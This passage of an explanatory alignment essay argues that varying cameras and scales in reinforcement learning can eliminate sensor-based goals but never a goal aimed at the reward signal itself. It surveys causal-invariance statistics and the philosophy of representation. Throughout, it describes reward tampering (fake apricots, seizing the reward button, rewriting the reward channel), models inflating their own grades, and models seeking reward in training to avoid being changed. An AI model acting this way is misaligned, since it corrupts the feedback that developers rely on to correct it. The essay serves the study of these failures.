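# Why varying sensors cannot separate outcome-directed goals from goals over the reward signal itself

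## What is the difference between wanting an outcome and wanting the reward signal?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, some process scores the result with a number called the reward, and a training program then alters the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers have trained game-playing programs and robots this way, and they use the same method on large language models that have already learned to predict text. Much of the appeal is that developers only have to recognise a good result, not specify the right actions beforehand.

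Recognising a good result takes instruments, and often people and software, and a trained system might learn to aim at one of these instead of the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches and writes about the risks of advanced AI, gave an example in *Environmental goals*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend). An agent is supposed to put one apricot on a plate. A video camera shows it the room, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot on the plate. As long as the person presses the button exactly when an apricot is on the plate, learning to cause button presses has the same result as learning to put apricots on plates.

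### From the apricot to the update

Quite a lot happens between the fruit and the training:

apricot → light → camera or eye → judgement → button → program → reward register → update

Light bounces off the apricot and reaches both the person's eye and the camera, which sends a picture to the agent. (If the person instead watches the camera's picture on a screen in another room, the reward depends on the camera too.) The person judges that the thing on the plate is an apricot and presses the button. A program turns the press into a number, say 1 for a press and 0 for none, and writes it into the reward register, the place in memory from which the training program takes it. The training program then changes the agent, and this change is the update.

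The reward process is the whole chain that turns events in the world into the number used for training, including human raters. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether models might feign good behaviour during training, Joe Carlsmith describes much the same sequence for present-day systems. An evaluator, which may be a human or a second model trained on human judgements, receives information about the model's behaviour. The resulting reward goes into memory, and the training program uses it to change the model. Carlsmith mostly treats these parts as one thing, because during training a model that does well on one of them nearly always does well on the others. That is reasonable for his purposes, but here we need to distinguish the parts because the question is which of them an agent's goal is about.

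"Goal" can stay a modest word. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training favours, attributes a motivation to an AI when something in it pushes towards the actions it believes will lead to a certain result. This is a way of predicting what the AI will do. It implies nothing about feelings, or about a component inside the network with the goal written on it. In that sense three goals concern us, and each has its place on the chain:

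- An **outcome goal** is about the first link, the state of the world: there is an apricot on the plate.
- A **sensor goal** is about the reading of a particular sensor: this camera shows an apricot.
- A **reward-signal goal** is about the far end: the register holds a high number, or whatever computes the number gives a high score.

In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky uses a strawberry to illustrate the difference between the outcome and the sensor data. When a teacher shows an AI a strawberry through a webcam, the AI receives a pattern of pixels. The teacher means "the thing causing these pixels is a strawberry", but an AI that learns "these pixels are a strawberry" could carry out its task by holding a picture of one up to the webcam.

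The chain also starts before the apricot. Yudkowsky's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* gives a longer version of the example that starts at the strawberry farm, where the concept "objects which come from strawberry farms" would also sort the training examples correctly. So an agent could settle on something too early in the chain as well as too late. The late links pose a distinct problem, partly because of what the update does.

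### What the update does

The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions given what it observes. In a modern system the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. An episode is roughly one attempt at the task, and each episode produces one reward. After some episodes, an update adjusts the weights to shift the policy towards whatever the agent did in the episodes that scored well.

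The smallest version fits on one line. Suppose the agent has only two actions, fetching an apricot and leaving the plate empty, and holds a preference $H$ for each. The higher the preference, the more often it takes the action; equal preferences mean even odds. After it takes action $a$ and the register holds reward $R$, a standard rule is

$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha\,(R-\bar R)\,(1-\pi(a)),$$

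where $\pi(a)$ is the current probability of the action, $\bar R$ is the average reward so far and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The other action's preference falls by the same amount when there are only two. Take $\alpha = 0.4$, even odds and an average reward of 0.5. If the agent fetches an apricot and the register holds 1, the preference for fetching rises from 0 to 0.1 and the other drops to −0.1. The probability of fetching goes from 50% to about 55%. Repeat this often enough and the agent fetches apricots nearly every time.

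The formula has no term for apricots or for the button. If the person had mistaken an orange ball for an apricot and pressed the button, the register would still have held a 1, and the formula would have strengthened whatever the agent had just done with the ball. Training a large network takes far more complicated calculations, but the world still affects the update only through the reward number.

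Textbooks usually assume that the agent can't change this number directly. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the agent's environment because the agent "cannot change it arbitrarily". This assumption is harmless for a program that plays backgammon, but it may be false for an agent that moves about in the same room as the button or works on the same computer network as the register.

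### Three numbers called "the reward"

The word "reward" can refer to at least three numbers, which usually agree. The first is the number in the register, which the training program uses to compute the update. The second is a copy in the log, which developers later read or plot. The third is a number shown to the agent itself, if someone has arranged to display it.

A model trained with reward often never receives it. *Models Don't "Get Reward"* points out that in the ordinary set-up, the model acts, the training program scores the episodes afterwards, and the model starts the next episode slightly changed. The essay compares this to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding only from those that do, which eventually produces a dog that sits on command even though no dog was ever given a biscuit. It also concludes that a trained model's goal will obviously be something other than getting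 more reward. The mechanics alone don't support that conclusion well enough, because people pursue plenty of things they never observe directly. The mechanics do establish that being trained by reward is different from having reward as a goal.

The numbers in the log and the register can differ once someone can write to one without the other. *The behavioral selection model* considers an AI that wants a high number in the log files. If it edits only the log, the training update is unaffected. If it can't edit the log, its best course is to do the task well, because good work raises both numbers. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes the converse case, in which a model that seeks the reward used in training would overwrite that number if it found a bug that allowed it, even if the logged reward stayed low.

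*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested language models that graded their own work. The models inflated their grades when those grades set the reward, but not when training ignored them. The update rule predicts this result, since a generous grade strengthens the habit of generous grading only when it sets the reward. The result does not show that the models wanted reward, because the update could have built the habit directly, without any goal behind it.

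From here on, "reward-signal goal" means a goal about the register or about whatever computes the number in it. Goals about the log or a display are closer to sensor goals, because each concerns one particular readout that developers can disconnect.

### When a goal fits the training

A goal *fits* the training if an agent that pursued it competently and with true beliefs would earn the highest available reward in every training environment. A training environment is any situation in which the agent acts, receives a score and is updated. The definition assumes competence and true beliefs so that low scores caused by other failings don't count against the goal. For example, an agent that wants apricots on plates but mistakes peaches for apricots will score badly even if its goal fits.

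Carlsmith uses a similar notion, the "max-reward goal", which leads to roughly the most reward that the model's other abilities allow. His example is a model that developers train to collect gold coins. If coins are the only round gold things the model ever encounters, "get round gold things" earns exactly as much reward as "get gold coins", so nothing in the training distinguishes the two goals.

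In its first, limited training, the apricot agent can only use its arm to move fruit around and onto the plate. The camera works, the person is attentive and the wiring is sound. An agent with the outcome goal puts an apricot on the plate. An agent with the sensor goal wants the camera to show an apricot, and an agent with the reward-signal goal wants a high number in the register, but each can get what it wants only by putting an apricot on the plate. All three earn 1 every time, so all three goals fit the training results, and a recording of the arm would look the same for each.

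Fit depends on what the training environments contain. If the agent can edit the log, the goal "the logged number is high" may stop fitting, because an agent that pursued it could edit the log, leave the plate empty and get nothing in the register. Fit also concerns what would happen if an agent had the goal. Whether training would give it that goal is a separate question, and a difficult one for large models.

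### When the agent can reach the later links

A follow-up to the essay on motives, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, argues that motives matter because different ones can produce identical behaviour in training and radically different results once the AI is in use. In the apricot example, the difference appears when the agent gains new abilities.

Arbital lists four ways in which the arrangement may then fail. The agent can make cheap fake apricots that fool the observer, gain control of the physical button, change which reward signal a press produces, or gain control of the channel that carries the reward. The table compares these with the honest method and the picture held up to the camera, and shows which goals each one would satisfy.

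| What the agent does | Outcome goal: apricot on the plate | Sensor goal: camera shows an apricot | Reward-signal goal: high number in the register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a real apricot on the plate | yes | yes | yes |
| Puts a convincing fake on the plate | no | yes | yes |
| Holds a picture in front of the camera | no | yes | only if the person is watching the camera's picture |
| Takes control of the button | no | no | yes |
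| Changes how a press becomes a reward | no | no | yes |
| Takes control of the reward channel | no | no | yes |

An agent with the outcome goal has no reason to use any of the tricks. An agent with the sensor goal would make a fake apricot or hold up a picture of one, but it wouldn't press the button, because that doesn't change what the camera records. An agent with the reward-signal goal would accept all four of Arbital's failures, and it has a reason to prefer the button if real apricots are expensive and the button is within reach.

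Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, sort such failures by where the interference happens. An agent may corrupt the information that reaches the reward function (the rule that turns information about the world into a reward), or it may alter the function itself or its output. The fake apricot corrupts the information, while rewriting the program that reads the button alters the function. Seizing the button could count as either, depending on whether one treats the person as part of the function or as a source of input to it. *Clarifying wireheading terminology*, a short glossary, has a separate category for direct interference with the signal entering the learning algorithm, such as setting the reward register. Here, "reward tampering" refers to all of these. The term excludes unintended rewards gained without interfering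 with the reward process, as when an agent exploits a careless instruction by putting a rotten apricot on the plate and receives a reward of 1.

None of this requires an unusual environment. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular series of moves in the game. A capable enough agent could in principle exploit this bug to set the score directly, using only the ordinary controls.

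Arbital traces all four failures to the problem of environmental goals. Designers want a result in the environment, but training shapes the agent around a signal it receives. They intended a real apricot on the plate to be the only effective way to produce that signal, but a sufficiently capable agent has other ways. Yudkowsky concludes that a reward button, or any goal or training update that is a simple function of the agent's direct inputs, will not work as an alignment method for sufficiently advanced agents. His wording assumes the agent perceives the reward, which is often untrue of language models, but the gap he describes between the apricot and the register exists whether or not the agent perceives the reward.

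Developers can try to separate the outcome goal from the reward-signal goal during training by swapping or breaking cameras, or by changing how the reward is computed and delivered. Can any such variation make the reward-signal goal stop fitting the training data while the outcome goal still fits? If not, will training produce a reward-signal goal, and how could anyone tell?

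## What does varying the sensors rule out?

If the designers of the apricot agent worry that it will learn to pursue what a camera shows, they can make the cameras unreliable during training while keeping the reward correct. An agent that wants a particular camera to show an apricot will then sometimes do the wrong thing and lose reward, and the training updates will weaken whatever caused the mistake. This works very well against goals about particular sensors, and it can take surprisingly few training environments.

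### One apricot, four environments

Suppose the room holds one apricot, which is the only thing the agent's arm can lift. Two cameras point at a plate, and the plate stands on a scale that reads 45 grams when the apricot is on it. There is a second plate nearby. A person beside the first plate checks it with their own eyes and fingers and presses the button exactly when the apricot is there, so the reward doesn't depend on the cameras or the scale. The trainers use four environments:

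1. Everything works.
2. A photograph of an apricot on a plate hangs in front of camera A.
3. Camera B points at the second plate.
4. The scale reads 45 grams too much.

The table gives the reward that a competent agent with each goal would earn.

| Goal | 1: all working | 2: photograph before camera A | 3: camera B on second plate | 4: scale 45 g too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The apricot is on the plate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
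| Camera A shows an apricot on a plate | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Camera B shows an apricot on a plate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The scale reads 45 grams | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each zero has a different cause. In environment 2, the camera A goal is already met, so the agent with that goal leaves the apricot alone (assuming that moving the arm takes a little effort). In environment 3, the agent with the camera B goal carries the only apricot to the wrong plate. In environment 4, the scale reads 45 grams with the plate empty and would read 90 with the apricot on it, so the agent with the scale goal keeps the plate clear. All of these agents know about the faults, because fit is defined for agents with true beliefs. The agent with the outcome goal earns full reward in every environment.

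Because of the photograph, camera A's picture no longer depends on what the agent does. This also rules out the goal "there is an orange blob in the middle of camera A's picture" and any other goal that concerns this picture alone. The trainers didn't have to think of every goal that involves camera A, look inside the agent, or guess which sensor it might fix on.

In Yudkowsky's toy version of the problem, which is a harder test, someone would have to exhibit an algorithm that learns a goal, can spoof its own senses, and still pursues only the real outcome. In the four environments above, only the trainers can spoof the sensors. Still, this training removes the agent's most obvious reason to hold a picture up to a camera.

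### The statistics of staying the same

Statisticians face a similar task when they try to separate the causes of something from its mere correlates. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed looking for relationships that stay the same when circumstances change. They start with a target variable, a list of candidate causes and data from several environments, and they assume that in every environment $e$

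$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e).$$

Here $Y$ is the target, $S^*$ is the set of its true causes among the candidates $X$, and $g$ is a fixed rule. The noise $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution in every environment and is independent of those causes. Anything else about the candidates may change between environments.

The procedure tests every possible set of candidates to see whether the target depends on it in the same way in all environments. It throws out the sets that fail and reports only the variables shared by all the remaining sets. If each test wrongly rejects a true relationship at most 5% of the time, the final list contains a false cause at most 5% of the time.

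In the apricot room, the target is the reward. Suppose that early in training the agent puts the apricot on the plate in half of its episodes and otherwise leaves it where it was. In environment 1, the probability of reward is 1 when camera A shows an apricot. In environment 2, camera A always shows an apricot, so the probability is 1/2. Camera A on its own fails the test because this probability changes between environments. When the apricot is on the plate, the probability of reward is 1 in all four environments.

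The guarantee holds only if no environment changes how the target arises from its direct causes. In the apricot room, this means the person must never change their standard for pressing the button. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both the target and its causes. Finally, the environments must differ. The method identifies no causes from a single environment, and adding environments can lengthen the list of identified causes but never shorten it.

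The amount of variation needed depends on the case. For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues proved that it is enough to disturb every variable other than the target, one at a time. They also showed that disturbing an effect of the target rules out only that effect. The same limitation applies to the cameras, since the trainers learn nothing from turning camera B about a goal that concerns camera A.

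Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, showed that under two conditions on the environments, the sets that pass are exactly those that contain all the target's direct causes and none of its effects. So "apricot on the plate, plus the colour of the wall" also passes, and the direct causes are distinguished only by being the smallest set that passes. The first condition is that the environments expose every set missing a direct cause, and the second is that they expose every set containing an effect. Either condition can hold without the other. If nobody creates the environment that would expose a variable, sets containing that variable can still pass.

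Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, proved a version of this for a simple linear model. They call a feature spurious if its link to the target can change between environments. If that link is the same in every training environment, no amount of data will identify the part that is truly stable.

These methods look for *direct* causes, and the apricot is a direct cause of the reward only if the list of variables leaves out the person and the button. If the list includes "the button is down" and the person makes no mistakes, "apricot" and "button" each pass the test on their own. The procedure of Peters and colleagues reports only variables shared by every set that passes, so here it would report nothing. That is the correct response to the data, but it doesn't help designers who hope to find the apricot.

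### From lists of causes to learned features

A neural network receives pixels and has to form its own features, rather than starting with a list of variables such as "apricot" and "scale". *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) adapts the idea to this situation. Its first example is a program that learns to tell cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the program learns to recognise landscapes and then fails on a cow at the beach. If 80% of the cows in one collection stand on grass and 90% in another, the difference shows that the background is an unstable clue.

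Their method splits the predictor into a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which predicts the label from those features. With $R^e$ as the average error in environment $e$, it solves

$$\min_{\Phi,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

The constraint requires the same classifier to be optimal in every environment, given the features. A feature whose meaning changes between environments will violate this constraint.

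A small example from the same work shows the drift. A cause $X_1$ produces $Y$, and $Y$ produces an effect $X_2$:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1).$$

Two environments have $\sigma^2 = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 20$. The best linear prediction of $Y$ from $X_1$ alone has coefficient 1 in both. From $X_2$ alone, the coefficient is $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tfrac12)$, which is about 0.95 in the first environment and 0.98 in the second. Only this small difference identifies $X_2$ as the unstable predictor. In the environment with $\sigma^2 = 10$, a learner that can use both variables would put a weight of about 0.91 on the effect, $X_2$, and 0.09 on the cause, $X_1$, because $X_2$ is the better predictor there.

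The best-known experiment in the paper uses images of handwritten digits. The program has to predict whether a digit is below 5, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong, so shape alone can give at most 75% accuracy. Arjovsky and colleagues coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in the training environments but only 17.1% in the test environment. Their method reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test.

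Reward training normally includes no such constraint. It adds up reward across environments, as ordinary training adds up errors. The apricot room is an easier case than the coloured digits, though, because a perfect score is possible in every environment, and an agent that relies on one sensor can't achieve that. Arjovsky and colleagues argue similarly that when some predictor makes no errors in any environment, driving the training error to zero is a sensible way to find an invariant solution, although it may take data from a great many environments.

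### How many environments does it take?

The number of environments needed ranges from two to too many to build, depending on the assumptions. Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem covers linear representations and requires more environments as the dimension of the data grows, though two were enough in their digit experiment. They couldn't prove a similar theorem for the nonlinear case.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) found a sharp threshold in the number of environments for a linear model. Let $d_e$ be the number of dimensions of the features that vary with the environment. With more than $d_e$ environments, and under mild conditions, the best solution ignores those features. With $d_e$ or fewer, the best solution relies on them, and some predictor that uses only those features can have a lower error than the predictor the designers wanted.

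In their construction, each varying feature, taken alone, changes its relationship to the label between environments. But when there are few environments, one can choose weights for a mixture of these features so that the changes balance, and the best way to use the mixture is the same in every environment. Breaking each of the apricot agent's sensors in turn therefore gets rid of goals about single sensors, but a goal about a mixture of them may survive.

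In the nonlinear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues built a predictor that matches the intended one on all but a tiny fraction of the training data. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, it uses the unstable features on nearly every input. The only protection they found was training environments that roughly cover the space of possibilities, and in that case ordinary training would do about as well.

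Other work reduces the number of environments needed by changing the model or the method. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the spurious features also vary randomly in how they spread and correlate. Its algorithm discards features in rounds and uses fresh environments for each round. The number of environments it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious dimensions, so doubling the dimensions adds a roughly fixed number of environments. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2023) divides the number needed by roughly the number of classes. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) needs only two environments besides the base one to recover a whole causal graph, provided the model has no loops and its noise can be worked out from the observed variables.

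Invariant risk minimization can fail even when there are enough environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) analyses a case with two binary features in which two environments are enough to identify the invariant predictor, but the practical version of the method still fails to find it.

I therefore put less weight on any particular count of environments than on Zhou and colleagues' finding that variety matters more than number. In their synthetic tests, the share of stable features correctly identified rose from 20% to 100% when a measure of how differently the environments disturb the spurious features was raised from 0.1 to 0.6. In a separate comparison, ten times more data raised that share from 70% to 100%. Training in a thousand rooms that differ only in their wallpaper would therefore not help rule out a goal tied to camera A.

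### Goals that use all the sensors

The four environments rule out every goal about a single sensor. A goal could also be about all three sensors, with the scale counted as showing an apricot when it reads 45 grams.

The simplest version is "at least one sensor shows an apricot". It fails in environment 2, where the photograph satisfies it from the start. But if the trainers had only switched off one sensor at a time, this goal would have earned full reward every time, because the two remaining sensors respond only to an apricot on the plate. So which goals the training rules out depends on whether a sensor fails by switching off or by giving a false positive.

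The goal "at least two of the three sensors show an apricot" fits all four environments. In environment 2, the photograph gives one positive reading, and the agent needs the apricot on the plate to get another. In environment 3, the second plate gives a positive reading only on camera B, while the proper plate gives one on both camera A and the scale. In environment 4, the empty plate gives a positive reading only on the scale, while the apricot gives one on each camera. This goal is a disjunction, a list of alternatives joined by "or": both cameras show an apricot, or camera A and the scale do, or camera B and the scale do.

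The trainers can add a fifth environment with photographs in front of both cameras. This rules out the two-out-of-three goal, because the photographs satisfy it while the plate is empty. But the goal "camera A shows an apricot and the scale reads at least 45 grams" still fits all five environments. Ruling out such combinations one at a time would be tedious.

A better approach is to disable all three sensors at once, by putting photographs in front of both cameras and jamming the scale at 45 grams. The readings are then the same whatever the agent does, so no goal about those readings alone, however they are combined, gives it a reason to pick up the apricot, and this one environment rules out all such goals. This is the strongest form of the method, and I think people who dismiss sensor variation because of disjunctions tend to overlook it.

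This depends on the reward staying correct while all three sensors are useless. In the example, the reward stays correct because the person checks the fruit with their own eyes and fingers. A goal about what the person sees and feels is therefore not ruled out, and the trainers can't deceive the person in the same way without making the reward incorrect. In some environments, they could replace the person with a chemical test of the fruit. That would rule out a goal about this particular person, but the goal "whichever instrument is working shows an apricot" would still fit the reward.

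Whether this last goal differs from the outcome goal depends on what "working" means. If an instrument works only when its reading matches what is on the plate, the two goals nearly coincide, although an agent might satisfy "every working instrument shows an apricot" by breaking all the instruments. If an instrument works whenever it is intact and aimed at the plate, a convincing plastic apricot will satisfy the goal without giving the designers a real one. Adding plastic apricots to the training helps as long as whatever determines the reward can distinguish them from real ones.

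### What a frog's brain state is about

Philosophers of mind met the same difficulty in explaining how an inner state can be about something in the world. When a fly passes a frog, light from the fly makes a pattern on the frog's retina, nerves fire, and the resulting brain state triggers a snap of the tongue. The fly and the retinal pattern both reliably cause that brain state. The problem of distal content is to explain why the state is about the fly, which is far along the causal chain (distal), rather than the pattern, which is near (proximal).

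Garson's *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* gives the example of a toad with midbrain cells that become active when a worm is present. One popular family of theories holds that an inner state is about whatever some mechanism has the biological function of responding to. The toad's mechanism has the function of responding to worms, but it does so by responding to worm-shaped patterns on the retina, and evolution favoured both responses at once. Training on reward is similar because it favours whatever earned reward, without singling out one link in the chain from the outcome to the reward signal.

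Garson separates this from a second puzzle, which is whether the toad's state represents the worm as a worm, a snack, or a small long thing moving lengthwise. The same puzzle arises in the apricot room, because "there is a fruit on the plate" earned full reward in every environment. Adding a room with a plum would resolve that puzzle, but it would not help decide between fruit and sensor.

Fred Dretske's essay "Misrepresentation" (1986) offered an answer, which Garson sets out and defends. Dretske conceded that a very simple creature, such as a bacterium that steers by an internal magnet, leaves the question open. But suppose an animal can detect a snake by sight or by sound, and either is enough to produce the same inner state. The two routes have the snake in common, and the state isn't about the sight or the sound, since each can produce it without the other.

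This reasoning underlies the sensor table, and it meets the same obstacle, which is that the state may be about "this sight or that sound" rather than the snake. Dretske responded by appealing to learning. A kangaroo rat that recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound may later learn to recognise their smell, and then some other sign, so any list of stimuli describes the rat only at one moment. If the state has one content throughout the animal's life, that content could be the snake but not a fixed list of stimuli.

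For the agent, this advice would mean continuing to introduce new kinds of sensor. If the agent learns to use a thermal camera or an electronic nose and still puts apricots on plates, its goal isn't about the two cameras and the scale it started with. This is evidence against any goal defined by a fixed list of sensors.

It is weaker against an open one. Slater argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that Dretske's appeal to learning doesn't establish, as he intended, that a state can misrepresent the world. If a rat reacts to a rope as if it were a snake, it has made an error if its state is about snakes, but not if the state is about whatever stimuli currently produce it. Dretske needs a reason to prefer the content that stays constant over the content that changes as the rat learns.

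Garson argues that the function is to respond to whatever stimuli the learning mechanism happens to recruit, and that no mechanism in the species has the function of responding to a particular finite list of stimuli. I don't think this settles the matter for the apricot agent, because that description itself refers to the near end of the causal chain, much as "whichever instrument is working" does.

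A later answer, from Peter Schulte, starts from perceptual constancy. As a tennis ball flies towards you, its image on your retina grows quickly, yet you see a ball of one size. A sheet of white paper looks white both in sunlight and in a dim room. The visual system produces the same inner state from widely different stimulation, while the size of the ball or the whiteness of the paper stays the same. One could still list all the retinal patterns and join them with "or", so Schulte adds a condition of naturalness, by which the state's content is the least disjunctive of its normal causes. Where two causes are equally natural, he picks the more immediate one. For example, if toads hunted insects that turned red after eating potassium, the toad's state would be about the red speck, not the potassium.

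Garson objects that the naturalness condition is ad hoc, because it gives the right verdict only by Schulte's stipulation that disjunctions don't count, and nothing else in the theory explains why they shouldn't. Schulte (2022) replied in *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content* that Garson's criticisms fail, and also criticised the Dretskean alternative.

The objection also matters in practice to someone training an agent. A philosopher interpreting a toad can adopt a rule against disjunctions, but a trainer needs the learning process to actually favour the least disjunctive cause. If it does, that would count against "camera A and the scale, or camera B and the scale" and in favour of the apricot. But it would give the apricot no advantage over a single late link that is present in every training environment, such as the number in the reward register, and Schulte's tie-breaker would favour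 the later link.

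## Why does a goal over the reward signal fit every training environment?

The trainers could rule out a goal about camera A because they could make the camera's reading wrong while keeping the reward right. They can't do this with the reward register, because it holds the number that the training program uses as the reward. If that number is wrong, the program trains on a wrong reward.

The table below lists the readings in the four environments after each of two actions the agent might take. In the sensor columns, 1 means that a camera shows an apricot on a plate or that the scale reads 45 grams.

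| Environment and action | Camera A | Camera B | Scale | Apricot on the plate | Register | Reward in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All working; agent delivers the apricot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All working; agent does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Photograph before camera A; agent delivers the apricot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Photograph before camera A; agent does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
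| Camera B on second plate; agent delivers the apricot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Camera B on second plate; agent uses the second plate | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale 45 g too high; agent delivers the apricot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale 45 g too high; agent does nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every sensor column differs from the reward in at least one row, while the apricot and register columns match it in every row. The apricot column matches because the person looked carefully and pressed the button at the right times, so a single mistake would break the match, whereas the register column matches because the number in the register is the reward. The trainers could add a thousand rows without finding one where these two columns differ.

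Developers could store the reward number in a different part of the computer's memory each time. This would rule out a goal about one particular memory cell, just as turning camera B rules out a goal about camera B. But the goal "whichever number the training program uses is high" would still fit every environment, and the argument is about this version of the reward-signal goal.

### The argument in steps

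1. In every training environment, the reward process puts a number in the register, and the training program uses it to update the agent. A situation that produces no such number isn't a training environment.
2. A goal fits if pursuing it competently and with true beliefs would earn the highest available reward in all of them.
3. An agent with the reward-signal goal chooses whatever it expects to put the highest number in the register. If it is competent and its beliefs are true, it earns the highest available reward.
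4. The reward-signal goal therefore fits any set of training environments.
5. An agent with the outcome goal chooses whatever is most likely to put an apricot on the plate. It earns the highest available reward only where nothing else would earn more.
6. So no set of environments can make the reward-signal goal fit worse than the outcome goal. The best the designers can achieve is a tie.

The same thing in symbols: let $J_e(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns in environment $e$. Let $\pi_R$ be the policy of a competent, well-informed agent with the reward-signal goal, and $\pi_O$ the policy of one with the outcome goal. Since $\pi_R$ earns the maximum in each environment,

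$$\sum_e w_e\,\big[J_e(\pi_R)-J_e(\pi_O)\big]\;\ge\;0$$

for any weights $w_e \ge 0$, where the weights say how often each environment comes up. When the trainers choose environments, they choose which terms go into this sum and how much each one counts. None of the terms is negative, so no choice can make the total negative.

Suppose the agent trains for 1,000 episodes. In 990 of them it can reach a real apricot, but in the other 10 it can reach only a plastic one good enough to fool the person. An agent with the outcome goal leaves the plastic apricot alone and collects a total reward of 990, while an agent with the reward-signal goal collects 1,000. If the trainers add 9,000 episodes with real apricots, the first agent's share of the available reward rises from 99% to 99.9%. Adding more such episodes would bring its share closer to 100%, but the agent with the reward-signal goal would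 still collect more.

Traps don't reverse the order either. The trainers might leave the button within the agent's reach but wire it to set the reward to 0 when the agent touches it. An agent with the reward-signal goal and true beliefs knows about the wiring, so it fetches the apricot. The trap catches only agents that want reward and are wrong about how to get it.

The usual remedy for a wrong goal is to train in situations where the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these distinguishing levels and assumes that pursuing the true goal reliably earns more reward in them. The photograph in front of camera A creates such a level for the camera goal. No such level can exist for the reward-signal goal, because wherever an agent pursuing the reward signal and an agent pursuing the true goal earn different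 rewards, the one pursuing the reward signal earns more.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, reach much the same conclusion about language models whose work an automated grader scores. They use "reward-seeking" to mean any tendency to act on beliefs about what the grader rewards, whether the model cares about approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. If such a model anticipates the grader correctly, it scores as well as a model that does what its developers intend, so training does not penalise its reward-seeking. They conclude that widening the range of training situations is not enough to remove the problem.

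Ngo (2022) gives an earlier version of this idea in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*. He expects the goals that carry over best to new situations to be those that training reinforced across many environments. Some will be goals the designers tried to reward, such as honesty. Others will relate to features of the supervision that never changed, so a model might aim for answers that sound plausible to its graders rather than true ones. Once a model understands how its training works, it could also pursue "maximize the reward the human supervisor will assign" directly. Ngo argues that training will reinforce this last kind of goal most consistently, because a model that has one will "never pass up a chance to increase reward", whereas a model with the intended goal will do so whenever the reward is wrong.

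Wrong rewards occur even in simple tasks. Ngo mentions a simulated claw that people were training to grab a ball. It learned to put itself between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so the human evaluators rewarded it.

In a later version of the work, Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann call goals about the physical set-up of training "feedback-mechanism-related". Their examples include maximising the number the supervisor records and minimising the loss variable, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They note that such goals correlate with reward whether or not the designers specified the reward well. They also say that this isn't a spurious correlation in the ordinary sense, which fits the difference between the register and camera A in the table. They set these goals aside because it is hard to predict what a model with such a goal would do after training,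 when nobody is running the feedback mechanism. That is a reasonable way to limit a paper, and it doesn't count against the claim that the goals fit every training environment.

The steps also apply to some goals that have nothing to do with the register. Ngo points out that a model with a long-term aim, such as making money, might seek high reward in training so that its developers deploy it or so that training doesn't change its aim. As long as seeking high reward remains its best plan, it earns as much as an agent that wants reward for its own sake. Varying the environments therefore doesn't eliminate these goals, or the reward-signal goal, which is the plainest example of the kind.

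### What the argument takes for granted

Step 3 is close to a tautology, because an agent that is good at getting reward gets reward. Readers could disagree mainly about the conditions that the definition of fit adds to it.

An agent with the reward-signal goal needs more true beliefs than an agent with the outcome goal. Both need to know about apricots and plates, but the agent with the reward-signal goal also needs to know what the person will reward. If it wrongly thinks the person has gone to lunch, it may leave the plate empty and earn 0, while the agent with the outcome goal keeps fetching apricots and earns 1. Højmark and colleagues report that current models do make mistakes about whether a grader is present and what it rewards.

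In real training, then, the outcome goal can do better for a while. But an update that follows such a mistake might either weaken the agent's interest in reward or teach it that the person never goes to lunch. Højmark and colleagues expect further training to reduce such mistakes, but they worry that it could do so by correcting a model's beliefs about what is rewarded without changing its preferences.

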